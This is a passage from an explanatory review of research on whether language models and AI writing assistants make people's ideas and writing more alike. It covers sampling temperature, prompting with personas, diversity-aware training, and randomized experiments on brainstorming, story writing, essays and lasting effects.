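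Reward models could also cause this. Developers often replace human raters with a reward model, a program trained to predict the raters' scores. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer and found that reward models matched human scores less well among answers that people liked about equally. A reward model may thus rank one of several equally good answers above the rest, and training would then make that answer more common.

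The direct evidence on tuning is mixed. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, a 2025 paper by Peter West and Christopher Potts that Deng and colleagues cite, states its finding in its title. Base models have been through pre-training only. But *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compared models across the later stages of training and found a less uniform pattern. Shared conventions appeared when models learned to imitate example answers, before preference tuning. Preference tuning then changed some of those conventions but did not narrow the output in every respect.

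Separate runs of a model also lack the differences in experience that separate people have. Neuroscience News, reporting on Wenger and Kenett's study, says researchers think LLMs may never reach human-level creativity because they have no bodies, intentions or personal experiences. Deng and colleagues' results support part of this explanation. Within a list of ten ideas, GPT-4o added new categories as fast as people did, at about one per idea. But the pooled ideas of 99 people covered 208 combinations of goal, need and form, while those of 99 GPT-4o sessions covered only 89, because different sessions produced similar ideas.

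When the researchers gave each session a persona to answer as, the sessions also reached 208. The personas were ordinary people picked at random from a public dataset, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. GPT-4o could evidently already produce the missing kinds of product but rarely did so unprompted. One sentence of made-up biography was enough to make the sessions differ, though a lack of bodies and memories may explain why they start out alike.

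### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature does little to increase diversity. When Terwiesch and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1, diversity rose from 0.62 to 0.68. Deng and colleagues tried 1.5, and the number of combinations increased from 89 to 97, still less than half the human figure. At 2.0 the text was often too garbled to categorise. Some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, don't offer the setting.

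At temperature T, the software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that at some point in an answer the model gives 90% to a familiar word and 9.9% to a less familiar one that would lead to a different idea. The remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over 10,000 words that make no sense there.

| Temperature | Familiar word | Less familiar word | Nonsense |
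|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| 2.0 | 21% | 7% | 71% |

The alternative becomes slightly more likely at a temperature of 1.5, but loses that gain at higher temperatures. Each nonsensical word is very unlikely, but there are thousands of them, and together they take up more of the probability. The familiar word remains more likely than the alternative at every temperature.

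Software can discard nonsense words before choosing the next word. One method, min-p sampling, drops every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. Jiang and colleagues used it with a temperature of 2.0, and 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They took this as a sign that the repetition is persistent. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p may be a weak remedy. They reanalyzed the human ratings collected by its inventors and found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. In the example above, removing the nonsense would leave the familiar word three times as likely as the alternative, even at a temperature of 2.0.

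### Prompts that vary the starting point

Changing the prompt increases the diversity of ideas more than changing the temperature does. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several approaches with GPT-4o. The students' ideas had a diversity of 0.773 on the same scale.

| What the researchers asked GPT-4o for | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Ideas from a different random student persona in each session | 0.757 |
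| New solutions to problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| Ideas that meet a random design constraint | 0.735 |
| Draft ideas, revised to be bolder and more different | 0.698 |
| Ideas after reading a random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
| Ideas, with no special instructions | 0.679 |
| Existing ideas made "bolder", twice over | 0.575 |

The approaches near the top all gave the model a relevant starting point that differed each time. A sonnet, which also differed each time but was unrelated to products, barely helped. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because GPT-4o made ideas bolder in a narrow range of ways, such as giving many of the products a scent. The approach that used students' problems did well partly because the students supplied the variety, so a company would still need a varied set of problems to start from.

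Stranger prompts didn't reliably produce more variety. Personas such as a Mars colonist or a sentient cloud produced less variety than a range of ordinary students. The constraints that worked best were extreme but possible, such as fitting inside a walnut shell. Asking for a product that runs on happiness undid the gain. Personas can also reduce variety. In the sustainable-business data that Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed, GPT-4's ideas were more alike with random personas than without any in all four comparisons.

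Deng and colleagues got their best results by combining ordinary personas with an instruction to draft ten short ideas and then revise them to be more different. The personas made sessions differ from each other but made each session's list more repetitive, perhaps because the model kept returning to the character's situation. The revision step counteracted this. The combined method produced 264 combinations, compared with 208 from people, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well. People who received similar revision instructions showed no improvement. The researchers didn't test whether the extra ideas were good, and personas add variety across users only if different users get different ones.

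*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a simpler prompt that asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical one, while a request for several jokes with their probabilities can produce less typical ones. Schaeffer and colleagues' results give reason to check whether such prompts add ideas or only new wording. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model to avoid what most LLMs would write. The answers' embeddings spread out, and the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance.

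A company can also ask the model for more ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues compared each student idea with its closest match in a growing pool of GPT-4o's ideas. The average similarity was 0.45 with 100 AI ideas and 0.52 with 1,000. It was still rising at 1,000, but was well below 0.8, the threshold Wharton researchers have used to count two ideas as the same. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the similarity rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Generating ten times as many ideas may be worthwhile when they cost almost nothing, but someone has to read them, and a larger pool doesn't help a person who asks for only one.

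### Training for variety

Getting variety through prompts takes work from users or whoever designs the product. Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should also preserve variety during training, so that people get it by default, but the researchers didn't test a way to do this. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a company can add varied instructions itself, so its users don't have to do anything, and that this is much cheaper than retraining.

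In one training method, DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), the model writes several answers to the same request, and a trained classifier groups those that mean the same thing. An answer earns a higher reward if it is both good and unlike the others. DARLING's developers reported in 2025 that this improved both quality and novelty compared with rewarding quality alone. The method directly addresses the problem that preference tuning favours the most familiar of several equally good answers. But it rewards differences among answers to one request, and doesn't give separate users different backgrounds to start from.

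### From the model's ideas to people's choices

People select, edit and reject what a model offers, and none of these comparisons include that step. It could make the final ideas more varied or less. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone the same ten ideas. If each idea is equally popular, two users will choose the same one 10% of the time. If 70% of users prefer the same idea and the rest are split evenly over the other nine, two users will match 50% of the time. This difference comes entirely from the users' preferences. Users may also reject all ten and think of something better, or combine one with an idea of their own.

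## Experiments comparing people with and without an assistant

Unlike tests of a model alone, randomised experiments include what people do with its suggestions. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant, then compare the two groups' pools of ideas. Random assignment spreads talent and effort about evenly across the groups, so if the pools differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant caused the difference.

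### Story ideas from GPT-4

Doshi and Hauser recruited 293 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. 95 worked without help, 100 could click a button to get one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could get up to five. The button always sent the same request for a given setting, and writers couldn't paste the answer into their stories. Nearly nine in ten of those with the button used it.

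Another 600 people read about six stories each, without knowing that some of the writers had help, and scored them on nine-point scales. The novelty score averages ratings of how novel, original and rare a story is. The usefulness score covers how well the story suits its audience and whether it could become a published book.

| Change compared with unassisted writers | One idea | Up to five ideas |
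|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the other stories, as a share of the range among unassisted stories | +10.7% | +8.9% |

The gains in quality are real but modest. When writers could get up to five AI ideas, novelty rose by 0.31 points out of nine and usefulness by 0.45. The similarity figures are harder to interpret. On the underlying scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. Doshi and Hauser divided these increases by 8.1 points, the gap between the least and most typical unassisted stories. That gap depends on two stories, so one much stranger unassisted story would have made the same increases look smaller.

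Access to five ideas gave better stories than access to one, and the stories were no more alike. This doesn't show that extra ideas protect variety, because the gap of 0.15 points between the two assisted groups could easily be chance, given that the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.24 points for the five-idea group.

Before writing, everyone took the divergent association task, which Doshi and Hauser used to measure each person's creativity. Low scorers gained the most from the assistant. When they could get up to five ideas from it, readers rated their stories 10.7% more novel, 11.5% more useful and up to 26.6% better written. High scorers' stories were already good, and their ratings barely changed. The assistant therefore closed most of the gap in ratings between weaker and stronger writers. This doesn't show that their stories became more alike, since two stories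 can get the same rating and have nothing in common.

Doshi and Hauser compared each story with an idea from GPT-4 to see where the similarity came from. For assisted writers, they used the first idea the writer had received. For the rest, they randomly picked an idea GPT-4 had produced for someone else on the same topic. Assisted stories were about 5% closer to the idea than unassisted stories were. Writers couldn't paste anything, so most of the assisted writers had probably borrowed parts of the plot.

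Participants couldn't reword the request or ask the assistant a follow-up question, and they didn't earn more for a good or unusual story. Doshi and Hauser think freer use would have raised quality further, but their data can't show whether it would have made the stories more or less alike. In The Public's Radio's *Research shows AI can boost creativity for some but at a cost*, the science fiction author Annalee Newitz objects that percentages can't capture creativity. This objection is fair for the quality scores but weaker for the similarity scores. After generating story ideas using the paper's methods, Newitz clearly saw how they would lead to similar stories.

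### Gifts, toys and a new shoe

Lee and Chung's six experiments with GPT-3.5 came closer to ordinary chatbot use because participants wrote their own prompts. They thought of gifts, designed toys from everyday objects or found new uses for household items, using ChatGPT, a web search or neither. Each person submitted one idea, and outside judges rated how original and practical it was. According to Scimex's *Struggling with a creative task?*, the judges included three experts with at least five years' experience in business, product management and consulting. ChatGPT kept its advantage on more complex tasks, but it was better at incremental improvements than at radically new ideas.

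Average ratings like these don't measure how often an idea recurs. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalyzed five of the experiments by comparing the ideas with each other. The Mack Institute reports that ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse than the other groups' in 37 of 45 comparisons. In the brick-and-fan task, 94% of the ChatGPT users' toys shared a concept with someone else's.

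The 45 comparisons come from five experiments and reuse the same participants many times, so counting experiments is safer than treating each comparison as a separate confirmation. Knowledge at Wharton mentions only one experiment without a clear drop in diversity, which leaves four of the five with a clear drop. The 94% figure may be somewhat too high because the rule used to calculate it can link unlike ideas, but that can't explain why nine people chose the same name.

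The diversity of ideas may also depend on the model. Axios reports that the Wharton researchers found more diversity with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, though still much less than among people.

Prochazka and colleagues found two minor coding errors and a typographical error in Lee and Chung's work, none of which changed the conclusions. They also rewrote the main analysis of two experiments in new code and got matching results. However, they couldn't have reproduced the results without the original code, because the paper left out some data-cleaning steps and some rules for excluding participants. They didn't examine diversity. The evidence on quality and diversity comes from the same participants, so a new sample would test both.

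Lee and Chung's analyses suggest that judges scored ChatGPT ideas about equally whether or not people had modified them. Prochazka and colleagues ran an extra check, using response time as a stand-in for effort, but their sample was too small for it to add much. Their figures imply about 93 ChatGPT users, so their correlation of −0.08 is compatible with true values from about −0.28 to 0.13. They could have missed a weak benefit from extra effort.

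Most of these participants had no professional stake in the task, but Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested people who did in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and randomly gave some of them GPT-4, in some cases with a short introduction to prompting. One part of the experiment asked consultants to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. Graders rated the work of those with GPT-4 about 40% higher than the control group's, but their ideas were more alike, and BCG itself reported a 41% fall in diversity. This is evidence that expertise and a realistic brief don't prevent convergence. The main weaknesses are that every consultant came from one firm and worked on the same product, and that the control group had nothing in place of the assistant.

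### Suggestions in the middle of a text

Some assistants suggest a plot and leave the person to write alone, while others keep offering text as the person writes. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, studied the second kind between March and July 2023. They hired 38 experienced writers and copy-editors through Upwork, a freelancing website, who wrote 300 argumentative essays on ten questions, such as which things students learn at school are most important.

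In each session, a writer wrote three essays, each on a different question. They wrote one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order. The version of GPT-3 was a base model, while OpenAI had tuned InstructGPT on human feedback. Pressing Tab brought up five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay. They used the two models about equally and accepted suggestions around 70% of the time. Roughly a third of each assisted essay came from the model.

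To compare arguments as well as wording, Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 reduce each essay to about seven key points. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the wording of these points overlapped between writers who had answered the same question. They also grouped similar points and counted the distinct ones. The counts below use one of the four cut-offs they tried.

| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
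|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between different writers' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Overlap among the five suggestions on screen | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Only InstructGPT had a statistically significant effect, raising the overlap between writers by about 8%. Overlap was also higher with GPT-3, but by only a third as much, so the base model may have had a small effect or none.

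Essays written with InstructGPT had the highest median overlap on seven of the ten questions, which allows a simple check on the result. If all three ways of writing were equally likely to have the highest overlap on each question, InstructGPT would have it on seven or more only about 2% of the time. This calculation doesn't assume that every pair of essays is independent, but the same writers appear under several questions, so the questions may not be fully independent.

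The software also recorded whether the writer or the model produced each character, so Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' own text from the model's. The writers used their own stock phrases no more often with a model than alone, and the points they contributed themselves overlapped no more among writers using InstructGPT than among those using GPT-3. The extra similarity was in the text InstructGPT supplied. This suggests that the assistant didn't make the writers themselves think more alike, at least within one session.

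The comparison fits the theory that preference tuning narrows a model's output, but it doesn't isolate tuning as the cause. This version of InstructGPT, text-davinci-003, also had a later base model than the GPT-3 in the experiment. The essays weren't rated for quality, so the lost variety can't be weighed against any improvement.

Suggestions can also make writing by people from different countries more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans on Prolific who had always lived in their own country. Participants wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long: descriptions of their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants wrote unaided. For the others, GPT-4o suggested up to ten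 words in grey whenever they stopped typing for a tenth of a second, and they could press Tab to accept.

The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without GPT-4o's suggestions to 0.54 when both writers had them (d = 0.44). Texts from the same country also became more alike, but the effect was smaller (d = 0.26 among Indians and 0.33 among Americans).

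Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from India with unaided texts from the United States, and vice versa, because a rise in similarity between two groups doesn't show which one changed. GPT-4o moved Indians' writing toward unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than it moved Americans' writing toward unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). The model's first suggestions help to explain this difference. When Indians began to name a favourite food, it first suggested pizza or sushi, and the first festival it suggested was always Christmas.

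There is only weak evidence that people changed their choices as a result. None of the 24 unaided Indians chose sushi, while three of the 36 with suggestions did. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, but a gap that size could be chance in groups this small. The share who chose Christmas was nearly the same in both groups.

The effect on how people described things seems stronger. Unaided texts about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones focused more on sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess a writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 91% on unaided texts to 84% on assisted ones. For the leave emails, which contain few references to food or festivals, it fell from 83% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted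 emails, so the program had learned very little from them. Corrected grammar doesn't explain these drops well, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

The study has two important limits. The first is that its main test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although they come from 118 people, so its p-values are much too small and the effect sizes are more informative. The second is that GPT-4o supplied about 53% of the average Indian participant's text and 42% of the average American's. Agarwal and colleagues describe Indians as adopting Western styles, but they compared whole texts, so much of the change could lie in the words GPT-4o inserted, as it did in the essays Padmakumar and He studied. The effect on readers is the same either way, but if the writers' own habits haven't changed, they should write as before once the suggestions are switched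 off.

### What to compare an assistant with

Most of these experiments compare using an assistant with using no aid, but without an assistant, few people looking for a gift idea would rely on thought alone. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) instead compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with instructions such as "Turn it upside down", created by the musician Brian Eno and the artist Peter Schmidt.

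Anderson and colleagues recruited 36 people and analysed data from 33. Each person had eight minutes for each of four problems, two with the cards and two with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two of the problems were to improve a stuffed toy and a jigsaw puzzle. The other two were to imagine what would happen if a fog hid everything but people's feet, and if gravity became very weak. They asked for as many ideas as possible, and for ideas that nobody else would think of.

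With ChatGPT, people listed about one more idea per problem, and their ideas covered 27% more categories. Their ideas were also closer to the average of everybody's ideas (d = 0.47, p = 0.038). But each person's own ideas varied about as much with ChatGPT as with the cards. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT doesn't make individuals fixate, but makes a group's ideas more alike by giving different people similar suggestions.

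This result agrees with the tests of models alone, where separate sessions produced overlapping ideas even when the ideas within each list were varied. However, it is weaker evidence against fixation than it seems, because a study of 33 people can miss a small effect, and the cards may cause some fixation of their own, which would hide any caused by ChatGPT.

Without an unaided group, it is also unclear whether ChatGPT narrowed the range of ideas or the cards widened it. Anderson and colleagues had thought the cards might narrow the range, since everyone draws from one small deck. They suggest this didn't happen because each person has to work out what a card like "Turn it upside down" might mean for a jigsaw puzzle, and people do so differently. ChatGPT's suggestions can be used without this step. Participants claimed 48% of the responsibility for the ideas they had with ChatGPT, compared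 with 64% for those they had with the cards.

Search engines are a more realistic alternative. They also show many people the same pages, but a page about toys rarely contains a finished answer to a problem about a brick and a fan. This makes Lee and Chung's web-search groups especially useful for separating the effect of outside information from the effect of a ready-made idea. The web searchers produced more unique toy concepts than the unaided group. But every unaided concept was unique, so the searchers could only have led by having more concepts in total, and their lead doesn't establish that searching beats thinking alone.

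None of the experiments described here used a human partner as the comparison, although many people would otherwise turn to a colleague or friend. Two people who talk may also end up with very similar ideas, but each pair has its own conversation, so ideas could remain varied across a thousand pairs. A thousand people who consult one model are in effect sharing a partner. A fair comparison would have to measure similarity between people from different pairs, because similarity within pairs would understate the diversity of ideas across the population.

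The right comparison depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a model's suggestions influence people should compare people who get suggestions with people who get none. A company deciding whether to replace its brainstorming meetings with chatbots should compare the ideas from both. A teacher whose students already use search engines should compare chatbots with search engines.

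### Why some experiments find less convergence

Convergence varies a great deal between experiments. Nearly all the ChatGPT toys overlapped, but Anderson and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of ideas that only one participant had, which averaged 0.74 per person with ChatGPT and 0.97 with the cards. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, while help was available, ideas varied about as much among people who had it as among people who did not.

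One likely reason is the number of ideas each person hands in. Lee and Chung asked for one, so a participant could simply submit the model's first good suggestion. Anderson and colleagues asked for as many as possible, and nearly two-thirds of their participants wrote down some of their own ideas before using ChatGPT. Only one person pasted in a whole answer unchanged. A longer list leaves more room for a person's own ideas and for suggestions the model makes less often. But the experiments differ in many other ways, so a proper test would randomly assign people to hand in one idea or ten.

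The timing of the help could also matter. Doshi and Hauser's writers stayed close to GPT-4's ideas even though they had to type the stories themselves, whereas Padmakumar and He found no loss of diversity in the text their writers contributed. These results are compatible, since a plot idea received before writing begins can influence all eight sentences of a story, while a continuation accepted halfway through an essay may affect little beyond its own paragraph.

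Testing the claim that assistants improve each person's work while making different people's work more alike requires measuring both quality and similarity in the same experiment. Doshi and Hauser measured both, as did Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and Lee and Chung's data cover both when combined with the Wharton reanalysis. Anderson and colleagues deliberately left quality out. Agarwal and colleagues measured speed instead, and found that with suggestions, Indians finished their texts 35% sooner and Americans 30% sooner. The Anderson and Agarwal experiments support the claim about similarity but don't show whether people's ideas got better.

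### From a short task to everyday use

Random assignment rules out one alternative explanation, that people with conventional ideas are more likely to use chatbots. It identifies the effect of offering a particular assistant for a particular task, which isn't quite the effect of using it. Doshi and Hauser counted everyone who had a button for requesting AI ideas, including those who never clicked it. If an unused button has no effect, dividing the effect of the offer by the share who clicked gives the effect on those who did. This changes the estimated rise in similarity from 0.87 to 1.06 points when one idea was available, and from 0.72 to 0.76 points when up to five were.

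These comparisons work only if people in the unaided group don't use AI. Three of Doshi and Hauser's supposedly unaided writers admitted that they had, and the researchers excluded them. Others may have used it without admitting it. Secret use makes the two groups more alike, which hides some of the assistant's effect. This problem has grown as chatbots have spread. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that an LLM had written most of their "human" answers, which suggests that online studies now need much stronger checks.

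The experiments are also short. Participants who write eight sentences or fifty words, or work for eight minutes, have little time to get bored with a suggestion and drop it. An author who spends a year on a novel might abandon the original plot entirely or build the whole book on it. Low stakes probably increase convergence, since people who gain nothing from an unusual answer have little reason to look past the first acceptable one. The consultants' results suggest that the effect persists among professionals, but they too spent only hours on the task.

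Participants in Anderson and colleagues' experiment could prompt ChatGPT however they liked, but their ideas were still more alike than with the cards. About 86% pasted in the problem unchanged, though 72% also followed up by adding context, asking more specific questions or requesting new answers. Those who tried more inventive prompts, such as asking for answers from a scientist or an athlete, didn't produce noticeably more varied ideas. Because participants chose their own prompts, this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized one would be.

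Most of the experiments tested a single model, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their exact figures can't be applied to current assistants. The problem may persist, though, since Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were less varied than GPT-4o's.

The usual design also has everyone in the assisted group use the same model. If only half of a population uses that model for a task, and people use it independently of one another, a quarter of randomly chosen pairs will consist of two users. Pew's figure of 44% of US adults using ChatGPT would put that share at 19%, even if all of them used it for the task. The experiments may therefore overstate how much similarity an assistant currently adds across a country. They are a better guide to a class or company where nearly everyone uses the same assistant.

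## What happens over time and after the assistant is removed

The experiments described so far end when participants hand in their work, so they can't show whether people who have used an assistant keep producing similar ideas without it. The answer determines whether a school or company could restore variety by switching the assistant off. A single round of brainstorming also can't show how ideas spread between people, since one person's AI suggestion can become the next person's example.

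### Five days with ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 university students for a week. Each day the students spent three minutes on the alternative uses task and then worked, with no time limit, on a product problem such as inventing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked alone on day 1. From day 2 to day 6, a randomly chosen group of 31 students had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, while the other 30 still worked alone. On day 7 nobody had ChatGPT. About a month later, the researchers asked both groups to think of uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT.

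ChatGPT raised the students' scores while they had it. The novelty score adds up the ratings of all of a person's ideas, and on day 6 it averaged 39.8 with ChatGPT and 14.8 without. On day 7, after ChatGPT was removed, the same groups averaged 17.6 and 13.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that performance fell back to baseline, which is roughly right, although the day 7 novelty gap only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The former ChatGPT users' product solutions were still rated more useful that day (p = 0.021), but one such result among about nine tests could easily be chance. For the sponge task, the paper's text reports no significant difference in novelty, but a table lists one in favour of the former ChatGPT users (p = 0.038). ChatGPT may have left a small benefit, but 61 people were too few to establish it.

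The paper's subtitle is "Creativity reverts and homogeneity persists". The second half rests on the average cosine similarity between different students' answers:

| | Uses for an object: unaided group | Uses for an object: ChatGPT group | Product problem: unaided group | Product problem: ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (nobody has ChatGPT) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
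| Day 7 (nobody has ChatGPT) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| A month later (nobody has ChatGPT) | 0.33 | 0.39 | – | – |

In both tasks, about four-fifths of the gap disappeared as soon as ChatGPT was removed. A month later, the gap for the sponge was 0.06, a little under half its size while the students were using ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues report p ≤ 0.001 for this gap, but if their test treated every pair of answers as independent, the true p-value is larger. The result also depends on a single object.

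They also reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and measured the area that each group's answers covered. On day 7 the two groups' uses covered equal areas, and a month later the former ChatGPT users' area was about a third smaller. This measure seems too noisy to settle the matter, because in the product task the ChatGPT group's area was already half the other group's on day 1, before anyone had used ChatGPT.

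### Ideas or strategies, then no help

Harsh Kumar and colleagues ran a larger but much shorter test in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*. They asked 460 people to find uses for a different object in each of three two-minute rounds. In every round, some people saw seven uses that GPT-4o had produced. Others saw seven strategies for thinking of uses, which GPT-4o based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with steps such as combining or reversing things. The rest had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute, as a distraction, and spent two minutes finding uses for a new object without help.

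Kumar and colleagues measured group diversity by repeatedly drawing seven ideas at random from people in the same condition and taking the median distance between them. In the unaided round, people who had earlier received strategies produced more similar ideas as a group than people who had never had help. People who had earlier received ideas showed no such lasting effect. The researchers give no significance test for the group-level drop in diversity, and their 150 draws all come from the same participants. The evidence about individuals is stronger. People who had received strategies wrote lists that were less varied (p = 0.017) and less original (p = 0.009) than the lists of people who had never had help.

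The researchers are unsure what caused this. Strategies take more effort to read and apply than ready-made ideas, so the people who received them may have been tired by the last round, or they may have come to depend on the help. The second experiment partly supports these explanations. In it, 640 people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Some received the answer from GPT-4o, and others received hints about related words. When the help stopped, the people who had received hints scored 10.6 percentage points lower than people who had never had any help (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Those who had received answers did not do significantly worse. This task has one right answer, so it can't measure diversity, but in both experiments the people who had been given the most to read and think through did worst once the help stopped.

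Kumar and colleagues also warn that such short exposure may understate the effect of daily use. The people who received ideas had little convergence to carry over, because they hadn't converged even while they had help. GPT-4o's suggestions for each object came from a stored set of 20, so two people who each saw seven would have had only two or three in common on average. Many of the people who received suggestions also seem to have preferred their own ideas, even though a scoring model rated GPT-4o's as more original. In Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, the students converged strongly during the five days they had ChatGPT.

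### Why similarity might outlast the assistant

The students might have remembered particular suggestions and used them again. Both studies ended with a new object, which makes this less likely, although some uses, such as a doorstop or a plant pot, suit many objects. This explanation also fits poorly with Kumar and colleagues' results, because the people who had seen specific ideas had the most to remember but showed no lasting convergence. A direct test would compare each person's later ideas with the assistant's earlier suggestions to that person. Liu and colleagues describe the later answers as "AI-like", but they compared the students' answers only with one another, not with ChatGPT's.

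The evidence that people pick up a method or a style is somewhat better. In Kumar and colleagues' study, participants who had received strategies tended to produce unaided ideas that resembled their own earlier ones (p = 0.052), which would happen if they were applying the same few strategies to a new object. People also pick up a chatbot's vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation and found that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a brief chat with a chatbot led participants to adopt its words, and they kept using them after a distracting task.

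Embeddings also pick up wording, so a shared vocabulary could make answers look more alike even if the ideas were just as varied. Liu and colleagues also counted the strings of characters that students' answers had in common. A month later, the count was still higher among former ChatGPT users (2.34 against 1.45), so some of the lasting similarity may be in phrasing. Sorting the sponge ideas into categories by hand and counting how many students had ideas in each would help separate similar wording from similar ideas.

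Answer length could also matter. Former ChatGPT users listed 5.4 kinds of use for the sponge on average, and the other students 4.3. If Liu and colleagues compared whole lists, longer ones would tend to look more alike, just as centroid similarity rises with the size of a pool. If a list's embedding is roughly the average of its ideas' embeddings, and every pair of ideas is equally similar, this difference in length would by itself raise similarity from 0.33 to 0.38, compared with the observed 0.39. But the same students had also listed more kinds of use on day 1, and their answers were no more alike then, so length is at best a partial explanation.

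Lower effort could make ideas more alike because people who have got used to help might stop at the first obvious answers, which others are also most likely to give. They should then also produce fewer ideas, but there is no sign of this. Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of ideas in the unaided round. On day 7 of Liu and colleagues' study, the two groups listed almost the same number of kinds of use, and a month later the former ChatGPT users listed more.

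Effort might still decline over a longer period. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students to compare those who took up AI at different times. Students who took it up finished their homework 30% faster and got better marks for it, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The full loss in entrance exams took about two years to appear. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes in their lives may have contributed, and exam scores don't measure the diversity of ideas. But if unaided creativity changes as slowly as exam results did, a test after one month would miss most of the change.

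Dropout could also make an effect appear to persist. Liu and colleagues collected 427 product solutions, seven for each of the 61 students, so nobody in their results missed a day of the laboratory week. They don't report how many students started the week and left, or how many of the 61 answered the follow-up. If a few former ChatGPT users with unusual ideas skipped the sponge task, the rest of their group's ideas would look more alike even if nobody had changed. Dropout is less of a concern in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, which took about 12 minutes.

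None of these explanations has been properly tested, and the effect they are meant to explain is small and uncertain. The longest of these follow-ups on diversity lasted about a month. De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled studies of this kind in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* and suggested only that homogenization "may persist" after people stop using AI.

### Passing ideas from one person to the next

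The main contrary result comes from an experiment in which people saw AI ideas without asking for them. For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues recruited 844 volunteers from 48 countries, mostly through a newsletter for creative professionals and a Reddit forum about interesting websites. Each volunteer had to think of one creative use for a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table or a bottle. Before answering, they saw a set of example ideas and ranked them by creativity.

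The examples linked the participants in chains. In the condition without AI, the first person in a chain saw six ideas that people had written for an earlier study, and then added one. The second person saw five of those older ideas and the first person's idea. Each person after that saw one fewer older idea and one more new one, until all six examples came from the people immediately before them, starting with the seventh person. After 20 people the chain ended, and a new one started with fresh ideas from the earlier study.

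In the other conditions, the examples also included a few or many ideas from GPT-3.5, either labelled as AI ideas or unlabelled. The human examples still came from earlier people in the same condition, so AI ideas could influence later participants indirectly but could not reach the chains in the no-AI condition. The researchers did not give GPT-3.5 any ideas from the chains. They planned 175 chains, seven for each object in each of the five conditions, and collected 3,414 ideas. Each volunteer could contribute up to five ideas, each for a different object and under a different condition.

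Without AI, ideas became more alike as the chains went on. The distance between them fell by 0.39 points per step on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.73), or about 7 points from the first person to the twentieth. With many AI examples, diversity stayed roughly level or rose slightly. These ideas were also more diverse overall, with effect sizes of 0.31 when the AI ideas had labels and 0.26 when they didn't. On this scale, 0 means no difference and 1 means every value in one condition is higher than every value in the other. Showing people only a few AI examples had a much smaller effect (0.11), and only when the examples had no labels.

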